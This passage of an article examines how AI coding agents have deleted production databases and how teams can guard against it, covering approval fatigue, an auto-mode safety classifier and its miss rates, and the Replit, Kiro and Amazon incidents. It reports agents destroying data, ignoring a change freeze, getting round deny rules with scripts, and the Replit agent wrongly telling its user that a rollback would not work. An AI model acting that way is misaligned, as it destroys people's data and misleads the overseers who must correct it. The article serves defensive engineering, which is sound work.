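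Terraform can prevent one version of this mistake. If someone saves a plan to a file and the state changes before they apply it, Terraform refuses to apply the saved plan. If Claude had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates, and Grigorev had approved it before Claude unpacked the archive, Terraform would have rejected the plan once the state file changed. A person who approves "run `terraform destroy`" in a chat doesn't get this protection.

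Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which is practical for one person with a small system but would be slow for a team that makes dozens of changes a day.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But the figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93 out of 100 were harmless. Measuring care requires counting how many of the dangerous requests people refuse.

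In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes a test of whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

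Auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers had no production systems at risk, so engineers working on their own databases would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default. The decline over a session is stronger evidence of fatigue, though some of the decline may come from hasty testers reaching 50 prompts more often.

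Anthropic reports that by August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. These plans describe intended work in prose, unlike Terraform's lists of changes. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Still, people evidently do reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge.

Surveys also suggest that care in one task doesn't carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved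 at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. However, developers who read line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Both figures depend on how respondents see their own habits.

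### Letting a second model approve

Auto mode lets the agent freely read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where version control can usually undo the edits. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged in that first step.

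The classifier in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it because they could persuade it to accept a bad action. Anthropic also hides the output of tools because an attacker could have planted text there. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

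Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It might therefore have allowed the deletion at DataTalks.Club, because the user had accepted the command and the danger came from a state file whose contents the classifier might not have received.

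The classifier did much worse in an independent test from April 2026. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 operations prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't examine. This gap matters for Terraform because people often keep a local state file in the project folder. Even among the changes it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

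The two sets of results are compatible. Auto mode seems good at catching commands that look dangerous, but much worse at catching reasonable-looking commands with the wrong target or scope. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, so the 81% figure may be out of date.

Inside Anthropic, auto mode has stopped one agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods and another from taking full administrator rights when the task required only read access to billing data. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which is a drawback when the user hasn't named the target clearly.

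### Warnings that tell the agent how to override them

Prisma is a tool that connects programs to databases and can change a database's structure. Its command `prisma migrate reset` deletes all the data and rebuilds the database. Prisma intended the command for development, but Madden (2026) admits in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that older versions of Prisma suggested it whenever they couldn't handle the database's state.

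A warning that all data will be lost gives a person a reason to stop and check which database they are connected to, but an agent may treat it as an obstacle to finishing its task. Prisma's error messages included the flags for getting past such warnings. One read, "Use --force to run this command without user interaction," and another named the flag `--accept-data-loss`. Madden blames this kind of hint for a case in which a user asked for a change to one field and the agent dropped 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this.

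In version 6.15, Prisma (2025) added a check for popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, that requires explicit confirmation if one of them tries to reset the database. The check protects only against agents that Prisma recognises.

Prisma 8 has no reset command. When no person is at the keyboard, its `db update` command lists any changes that would destroy data and refuses to make them. The `-y` flag then accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas the earlier `--accept-data-loss` flag accepted any loss. This is an improvement, but an agent could add `-y` itself, and Madden describes nothing that ensures a person has read the list.

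Prisma 8 also records which version of the structure each database has, and refuses to run a migration (a prepared change to that structure) on a database with a different version from the one the migration was written for. This can stop a migration when the connection string, which tells the tool which database to use, is wrong. But staging and production can have the same version, and the check would then accept either, so Madden's claim that it always stops such a migration is too strong.

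A refusal message meant for agents shouldn't mention the override flag. The agent may still get the flag from the documentation, so the override should also require something the agent doesn't have, such as a credential that only a person holds.

### Sorting actions into four classes

The more often a tool asks for approval, the less attention each request is likely to get, so a team should reserve approval for actions where a person's judgment is useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that sorts actions by how reversible and how damaging they are, then refuses some, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. A fourth class is useful for actions that run without approval but leave a record that someone reads. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

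- **Free:** The agent runs the command, and nobody needs to check it.
- **Logged:** The agent runs the command and records its target and how to undo it. A person reads the record later.
- **Approved:** The agent waits until a person has approved this action on this target.
- **Forbidden:** The agent's credential doesn't allow the action, so a person has to carry it out.

A team can sort an action as follows:

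1. Work out what the action will do, from the plan or by reading the script. If it changes nothing and reveals no secrets, it is free.
2. Check that an exact identifier, from the user or from a fresh lookup, matches the intended resource and no other. If it doesn't, the agent should ask which resource the user means before going further. Approval is no substitute, because the approver may be guessing too.
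3. Decide whether the team can fully undo the action, using a method that someone has tried.
4. Decide whether anyone besides the person who gave the task depends on the system.

An action needs logging but not approval if the team can undo it and nobody else depends on the system. It is forbidden if the team can't undo it and other people depend on the system. All other actions need a person's approval, including reversible changes to shared systems, where Ji and colleagues found agents most likely to act too broadly.

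These six commands use invented names, and each has a certain target:

| Command | Can the team undo it? | Do others depend on the system? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl logs checkout-7f9` | Nothing to undo | Yes | Free |
| `terraform plan` | Nothing to undo | Yes | Free |
| `kubectl delete pod checkout-7f9 -n dev` | Yes, Kubernetes replaces the pod | No | Logged |
| `terraform apply orders.tfplan`, to enlarge the orders database | Yes, with another short interruption | Yes | Approved |
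| `aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier test-7 --skip-final-snapshot` | No | No | Approved |
| `terraform destroy` in the production folder | No | Yes | Forbidden |

The agent should be free to run `terraform plan` only if it can't edit the Terraform files first, because those files can make Terraform run other programs while it plans. It should be free to read logs only if they contain no passwords or customer data. Deleting the test database needs a person's approval unless the agent has AWS take a final snapshot first and the team has practised restoring one, in which case the deletion only needs to be logged.

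An action's class depends on its effect, so the same command can belong to different classes. A `terraform apply` that replaces the orders database with an empty one is forbidden, while one that enlarges the orders database only needs approval. A standing permission for `terraform apply` would allow both. Such permissions are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

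Teams can do part of this sorting in the agent program's settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies the user's "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier evaluates an action. But an agent can get around such rules with a script, as happened in a post that Grigorev described to Rootly, so teams have to block forbidden actions by limiting the agent's credentials.

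Under these rules, a person would need to approve restarting a failed production service. The restart can move to the logged class if it is on the team's list of repairs agreed in advance and a program limits how much the agent can restart at once.

The set of actions that need approval tends to grow because asking feels like the safe choice. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people outside the software industry write rules for an agent that handled email, travel and purchases. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when the agent then asked to do things beyond its task, they approved 67% of those requests. People in another group, who had set no rules and were asked about every action, approved 40%. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers without randomising, and everyday errands differ from running servers, so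 the gap may not carry over to cloud infrastructure.

For each action in the class that requires approval, the team should write down what the approver will check, such as the number of resources and the database's identifier. If nobody can name a check, approval adds a step without adding protection, and the action belongs in another class. As in Anthropic's experiment, the team can also occasionally send approvers a dangerous-looking request that isn't connected to a real command. If they approve it, they are probably getting too many requests or too little information about each one.

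## Which change-management practices work for AI operators

A company that runs its systems through agents may make hundreds of changes a month, and approving individual actions doesn't settle how to handle them all. Change management covers this. It is the process of proposing, reviewing, scheduling, releasing and undoing changes to live systems. Companies developed these practices for human engineers, and the practices rely on assumptions that usually hold for them.

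### What the usual practices assume about the operator

| Assumption about the operator | A practice that relies on it | How an agent differs |
|---|---|---|
| Works at limited speed | Second-person review | It can produce changes faster than anyone can read them |
| Knows the context | Written procedures | It knows only its training, its instructions and what it looks up |
| Fears the consequences | Change freezes announced by email | It has no job or reputation to lose |
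| Answers for the result | Separation of duties | Only the people who gave it the task and the access can answer for it |
| Learns from the last mistake | Reviews after incidents | It starts the next session without the lesson unless someone has written it down |

These assumptions don't always hold for people either. Engineers approve changes they haven't read, and when they leave the company they take what they learned with them. But most engineers slow down when they realise they are working on a live database. In UnderSpecBench, mentioning high stakes in the prompt barely changed how often agents acted. Anthropic's sandbox results suggest that training can make agents more careful, but a company that uses another company's model has little control over how it is trained.

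### Change freezes and the Replit deletion

During a change freeze, nobody may change the live system, usually because staff are on holiday or sales are at their peak. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and runs applications from plain-language descriptions, deleted a live database during a freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. According to Fortune, the project was under a "code and action freeze" when the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

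When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission, ignored instructions to wait for approval, and panicked when its queries returned nothing. As at PocketOS, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

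Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. The database separation and the planning-only mode limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on whether it obeys a freeze.

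A change freeze is just as justified when agents do the work, because few people are available to repair a fault on a public holiday. But announcing the freeze is less reliable with agents than with engineers, who hear about it from colleagues and remember it the next day. An agent receives the announcement as one instruction among many, and it may be missing from a new session or a scheduled task set up a month earlier. The organization should therefore enforce the freeze by withdrawing the agents' write permissions for those days, and keep an emergency credential that only a person holds.

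Unreleased changes also accumulate during a freeze. If the shop's agents finish 30 changes a day and a freeze lasts 14 days, 420 changes will be waiting when it ends. Releasing them all on the first morning would probably be more dangerous than not having a freeze. The shop can limit the backlog by giving its agents less to do during the freeze.

Lemkin was one person experimenting with a mid-2025 agent, without an operations team. Newer agents probably follow declared freezes more often, but nobody seems to have published measurements of this.

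### Second-person review and the Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the cause on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

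Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior AWS employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It wrote that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

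Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that user error was to blame "in both instances" and that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon therefore seems to accept that something happened but dispute whether it counts as an AWS event.

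The central claim, that Kiro chose the deletion, comes from anonymous sources. Amazon didn't deny it in its statement, but the statement doesn't mention Kiro or a deletion. It also gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

If the Financial Times is right, no second person reviewed the deletion. A colleague who saw a proposal to delete a production environment would probably have asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which could mean that a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's session. If only the session is approved, an agent could still delete something without further review.

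Agents make it easy for one person to satisfy a two-person approval rule. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to enlarge a database. The agent opens a pull request under its own name, and the engineer approves it. The repository records an author and a different approver, but only one human has looked at the change, and that person wanted it to go through. Organizations should count whoever requested a change as its author and require someone else to approve it.

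### Why "user error" and "AI error" can both be true

On the newspaper's account, the Cost Explorer interruption had at least three necessary causes: a role with too many permissions, an agent that chose to delete the environment, and no one to stop it. The first is a user error, the second is arguably an AI error, and the third is a fault in Amazon's process. Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error", but both may have contributed.

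Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Whether the AI tool's involvement was a "coincidence", as Amazon also said, depends on how often engineers and agents would each choose to delete it. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 task in 20 runs under a role that is too broad, and that an engineer wrongly chooses a destructive step once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000. Over a million tasks each, engineers would cause 5 outages and agents 50. Correcting every role would prevent all of them, which supports Amazon's choice of fix. But with the roles uncorrected, using agents instead of engineers would add 45 outages, so the agent's involvement would not be a coincidence.

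Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon published no figures for it, and the Financial Times had none. If agents make such mistakes no more often than engineers do, Amazon's description is fair.

How a company classifies these incidents affects what it fixes. A company that classifies them all as "user error" will train its staff and tighten its access roles, but may never ask whether the agent should propose deleting environments at all. Classifying them as "AI error" could lead it to ban the tool and leave the overly broad role in place for the next engineer. Mandatory review is useful in both cases.

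### Separation of duties when the colleagues are agents

Under separation of duties, the person who writes a change can't also approve and release it. The rule protects against fraud as well as mistakes, since a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice.

A company could assign writing, reviewing and releasing a change to three different agents, each with its own credential. This preserves part of the benefit of separating those duties, because a writing agent that can't release anything can't destroy a database by itself. But the three agents are less independent than three employees. If they run on the same model, they may misread a vague request in the same way. If they all read the same logs, text planted there could mislead all three.

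The reviewing agent is more useful if it works from different information from the writing agent. It could receive the original request, the Terraform plan and the current state of the target, but not the writing agent's explanation. Anthropic's auto mode similarly hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. Using a model from a different company might also reduce shared errors, though it would not remove them.

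Whoever is accountable for an agent's change also needs a fair chance to check it. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked it closely. Engineers have good reason not to report the next near miss if their employer encourages them to use the tool and then blames them for what it does under a misconfigured role.

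### Written procedures and the outages at Amazon's shop

Amazon's retail website and app had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours, and more than 22,000 of them reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed the outage on a "software code deployment".

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". He wrote in a briefing note for an operations meeting that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

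Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It repeated the last point to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Perhaps the note described a plan that never became a rule, but neither side has explained the contradiction.

Amazon seems to have tightened its process. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that rule applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI, it would be compatible with Amazon's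 denial.

The incident that did involve AI is a good test of written procedures. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than they should have. But by Amazon's own account, the tool's advice contributed to the error. An engineer reading the old page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's date or known that the team had replaced the system it described.

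Written procedures suit agents better than people in some ways, because an agent can read the whole procedure every time, at any hour, without skipping tedious steps. However, many procedures leave out what the team already knows, such as that step 4 has been wrong since the spring. Engineers fill these gaps by asking a colleague, but an agent may fill them with a plausible guess and can present it as confidently as the correct steps.

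Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but other pages will go out of date. It could give each procedure an owner and an expiry date, and let agents use only current ones. It could also turn the most common procedures into scripts that check their own inputs, so that nobody has to interpret them. Changes to the wiki should require review, because anyone who can edit a page that agents rely on can influence what they do.

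If Amazon had required senior sign-off for "AI-assisted" changes, the rule would have suited this incident poorly. The engineer took advice from a tool and then acted, so the change may not have looked AI-assisted to anyone. Where AI writes most of the code, the same rule sends nearly every change to a few senior people. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers already said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them. A rule based on how critical the system is, like the reported 90-day reset, avoids both problems.

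### What happens to review when the number of changes doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

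The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

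For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, about 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore doing more real reviewing, but the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers' fixes didn't cluster after AI-written changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Their data also comes from developers' code at a single company that was unusually keen on AI. The results show how review breaks down when there are too many changes, but not what happens when agents hold production credentials. A company can usually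 fix a bad code change by reverting it, but reverting a change that deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

Other studies also find thin review, though the causes differ. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the code had theirs accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. A company might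 do better to watch for individuals whose work nobody reviews than to treat all AI-written changes as suspect.

DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, measures stability by the share of deployments that fail and the share that are unplanned repairs of production problems (RedMonk, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams that use more AI have less stable releases, and concludes that more changes lead to instability where testing, version control and feedback are weak. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI similarly concludes that organisations without mature platforms and strong reviews amplify their existing problems.

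The stability finding is a correlation from a survey in June and July 2025, and it may arise because teams under pressure both adopt AI faster and release carelessly. It covers AI in software development generally, so it doesn't distinguish an assistant that completes a line of code from an agent that runs commands on a live system. DORA's measures are also shares, so they reveal little about the total number of failures. If the shop releases 100 changes a month and 5% fail, it has 5 failures. If agents double the releases and the rate stays at 5%, it has 10, and the same few people have to deal with them.

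Vendors' figures are mixed. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% among 22,000 developers. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work to managers who are worried about problems like this. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, looked at more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates on the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low. Code can pass tests more often and still cause more incidents, because tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

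The need to patch security flaws quickly puts a different kind of pressure on change management. Officials traced a fault in the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network on 17 November 2026 to a patch for flaws that researchers had found in the programming language PHP the month before. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes security executives who say that AI now finds flaws faster than companies can test the fixes. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked that week's bank outages to patches. But Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, counts nine outages in the news that week and finds that only the NSA's was explicitly reported to involve patching. JPMorgan Chase, for example, blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems.

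Neither account says that an agent wrote or installed the NSA's patch. People may have done both, and AI seems to have contributed by speeding up the discovery of flaws. The fault is therefore evidence about hurried changes, whether people or agents make them. Companies can't solve the problem just by slowing down, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while its fix waits for review. Urgent patches need a faster process with fewer approvals, but it should still include a trial on a small part of the system.

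### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small share of customers or machines. The system automatically monitors errors and undoes the change if they increase. This practice carries over to agents better than any other because it relies on none of the five assumptions. It limits the damage from a bad change whether or not the operator understood the change. It would also help keep mistakes from spreading too far, which Amazon identified as the problem in its retail incident.

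A staged rollout needs enough time and traffic to reveal a fault. Suppose an online shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and tries each change on 5% of its customers for two hours. If a change breaks one checkout in 100, the trial covers about 100 orders, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The checks would then detect no problem, and the faulty change would reach every customer.

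Agents make that worse by leaving less time for each trial. The shop can release at most 12 changes a day if it tries them one at a time. If its agents produce 30, it has to shorten the trials, run several at once or bundle changes. If one change in a bundle of three is bad, a rollback also removes the two good ones, and someone has to find the bad one.

In mid-2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman described this bottleneck at his own company in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. He said that teams who build with AI spend more of their time "babysitting deployments" because the deployment systems haven't caught up. Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after AI helped more than double the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

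Staged rollouts work poorly for deletions. A company can release a new checkout page to 5% of its customers first, but it can't test the deletion of a database that way. Rolling back doesn't recover the data, because applying the old infrastructure code again only creates an empty database. Staging helps only where the system has separate parts, such as cells or regions, and the company can start with the least important one, though it still loses the data in that part.

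The agent also must not be able to edit the health checks. In Azure's February 2026 outage, defective checks let an error spread from region to region. An agent that can edit the checks could cause the same failure while trying to get a release through, for example by raising the number of errors allowed.

A rollback can also cause a loop. An agent told to enlarge a cache may find the old size in place, conclude that its change was lost, and apply it again. The pipeline should therefore block any change it has rolled back until a person approves it, and give the agent the reason.

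### Reviews after incidents

After an outage, well-run companies hold a review to work out what happened and what to change. Amazon calls its version Correction of Error and says it has used it for more than two decades. Reviewers usually start by asking the operator what they saw and why they acted as they did, and most try to avoid blame so that people answer honestly.

An agent's answers about an incident are unreliable, even though fear of blame won't make it hide anything. The Replit agent, for example, was wrong about the rollback during the incident. The transcript is a much better source because it can show every command and result in order, which no engineer could recall. The company has to collect it before anyone closes the session or wipes the machine. It also needs the cloud provider's log, because a transcript doesn't show what a script did after the agent started it.

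Reviewers can also rerun an agent's incident with and without the suspected cause, as Wang and colleagues did. They can't do this with an engineer, so they have to rely on the engineer's own account. The shop could rerun its incident on a copy of its system. If the agent deletes the test database in 6 out of 20 runs with the misleading wiki page and in none without it, the page is very likely part of the cause.

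Learning from incidents is the weakest part of change management for AI agents. An engineer who has deleted a production database will probably check the target from then on, but an agent starts its next session with the same model and the same tendencies, so a review that ends with "be more careful" changes nothing. The review has to produce a lasting change, such as a narrower credential, an automatic rule, a corrected procedure or, least effective, a line in the agent's instructions. Replit's separation of databases and Amazon's mandatory peer review are examples.

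When an organisation switches to a new model, lessons from past incidents may no longer apply if they depended on the old model's behaviour. The organisation should keep each reconstructed incident as a test and run all the tests before giving a new model access to production. The tests take some work to maintain, and passing them is weaker evidence of safety if the new model recognises them.

Reviews also need an accurate record of whether an agent took part. An early version of Amazon's document for the March meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to press reports that Roytburg cites. Amazon may have had a good reason, since it says AI played a part in only one of the incidents. But if a company records an agent's involvement only when it has decided that the agent was to blame, it can't find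 out whether changes made with agents fail more often than others. A field on every change and incident record that names any agent and model involved, regardless of fault, would make that comparison possible.

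## Preparing to stop an agent and restore what it deleted

Rolling back a release doesn't restore a deleted database. How much a company loses depends on what it set up beforehand: whether the provider refuses the deletion, whether someone can undo it, whether there is a backup the agent couldn't reach, and whether anyone has practised restoring from that backup.

### Deletion protection and soft delete

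Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. It stops deletions that nobody specifically intended, such as a `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file. Its only drawback is an extra step when somebody does want to delete the resource.

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS after DataTalks.Club lost its database, but in the account he published as alexeyondata, he notes that anyone can still switch it off from the command line. AWS even suggests doing so in the error message it returns when it blocks a deletion. Switching it off on AWS takes one `ModifyDBInstance` request, the same operation the online shop's agent needs to enlarge the orders database. The shop's policy separately forbids its agent to delete databases, but an agent with administrator rights could disable the protection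 with one request and delete the database with a second. Terraform's own setting, `prevent_destroy`, is a line in the database's block of code, so an agent that removes the whole block also removes the protection.

Soft delete, which Atlassian promised after its outage, delays permanent deletion so that someone can undo any deletion they notice in time. A company that uses it pays for storage a little longer and has to wait when it needs to erase something quickly, for example at a customer's request.

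An agent can bypass soft delete by choosing permanent deletion, as Atlassian's script did, or by using a route that has no delay. The delay can also be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Soft delete for a storage volume doesn't cover the data inside it. If an agent logs in to a database on the volume and drops every table, the volume is still there, so the provider has no deleted volume to restore.

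### Backups that the agent's credential cannot reach

A backup in the same account as the database protects against a broken disk, but an agent with broad permissions can delete both. The shop should copy its backups to a second account, where the production credentials don't work. AWS can also lock backups so that nobody, including an administrator, can delete them before a set date.

An agent might still reach these copies if its role can assume a role in the backup account. From the production account, it could also switch off the job that makes the copies, or delete the encryption key if the key is kept there. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, which gives someone time to notice. But if the copying stops, nobody may notice for months unless an alarm goes off when a new copy fails to arrive.

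At ten cents per gigabyte a month, a second copy of a 500-gigabyte database costs $50 a month. A company that locks too many copies by mistake has to keep paying for them until the lock expires.

### GitLab's failed backups in 2017

GitLab, which hosts code repositories, had several ways to recover its database when an engineer accidentally deleted it late on 31 January 2017. The engineer was trying to repair the standby copy and wiped the main server instead. They stopped within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what the engineers found when they looked for a backup:

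| What GitLab had | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| A daily export to Amazon S3 | The storage was empty |
| Disk snapshots in Azure | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| A standby copy of the database | Engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair |
| A daily snapshot for the staging system | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

The export had been failing because the export program was made for version 9.2 of the database software, while GitLab's database ran version 9.6. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the right authentication. Nobody noticed the failures because nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed the other backup methods were enough.

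By luck, a GitLab engineer had made an extra snapshot about six hours before the deletion, to test something in staging. GitLab restored from it and lost the changes made since, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks.

A single practice restore would have revealed the empty storage, and probably the slow disks too. GitLab afterwards began taking hourly snapshots, and its planned repairs included automatic restore tests and making someone responsible for the safety of the data. It decided to focus on recovery instead of blocking particular commands because data can be lost in many other ways, and that reasoning applies equally to agents.

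More frequent copies reduce the loss further. With point-in-time recovery, the database continuously saves a log of its changes, and an engineer can restore it to a chosen moment, such as the second before a deletion. Railway's version for MySQL databases can restore to within about a minute of the present. Railway builds the restored database next to the damaged one, so the engineer can still inspect the original.

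### How PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back

Both companies recovered because their provider had a copy that the customer couldn't see.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer could find | A three-month-old copy | A log entry for the previous night's snapshot, but no snapshot |
| What the provider had | Offsite copies meant for disasters such as a data centre failure | A snapshot visible only to AWS staff |
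| Time until the data was back | More than 30 hours, probably less than five days | 24 hours |

Railway hasn't published how long the PocketOS recovery took. Crane was still waiting after 30 hours, and a customer says Railway announced the recovery on 29 April, five days after the deletion.

At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev opened a support ticket around midnight, then paid for a support plan that promised a reply within an hour and added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the request was to delete the database and all its snapshots. While AWS restored the hidden snapshot, Grigorev quickly rebuilt the servers and network from code. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows of course answers, and he had no other way to recover those from older courses.

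Companies should not count on a rescue like this. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer had deleted a group of tables from a database. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then asked for an engineer to investigate, pointing out that Railway had used its offsite copies for PocketOS.

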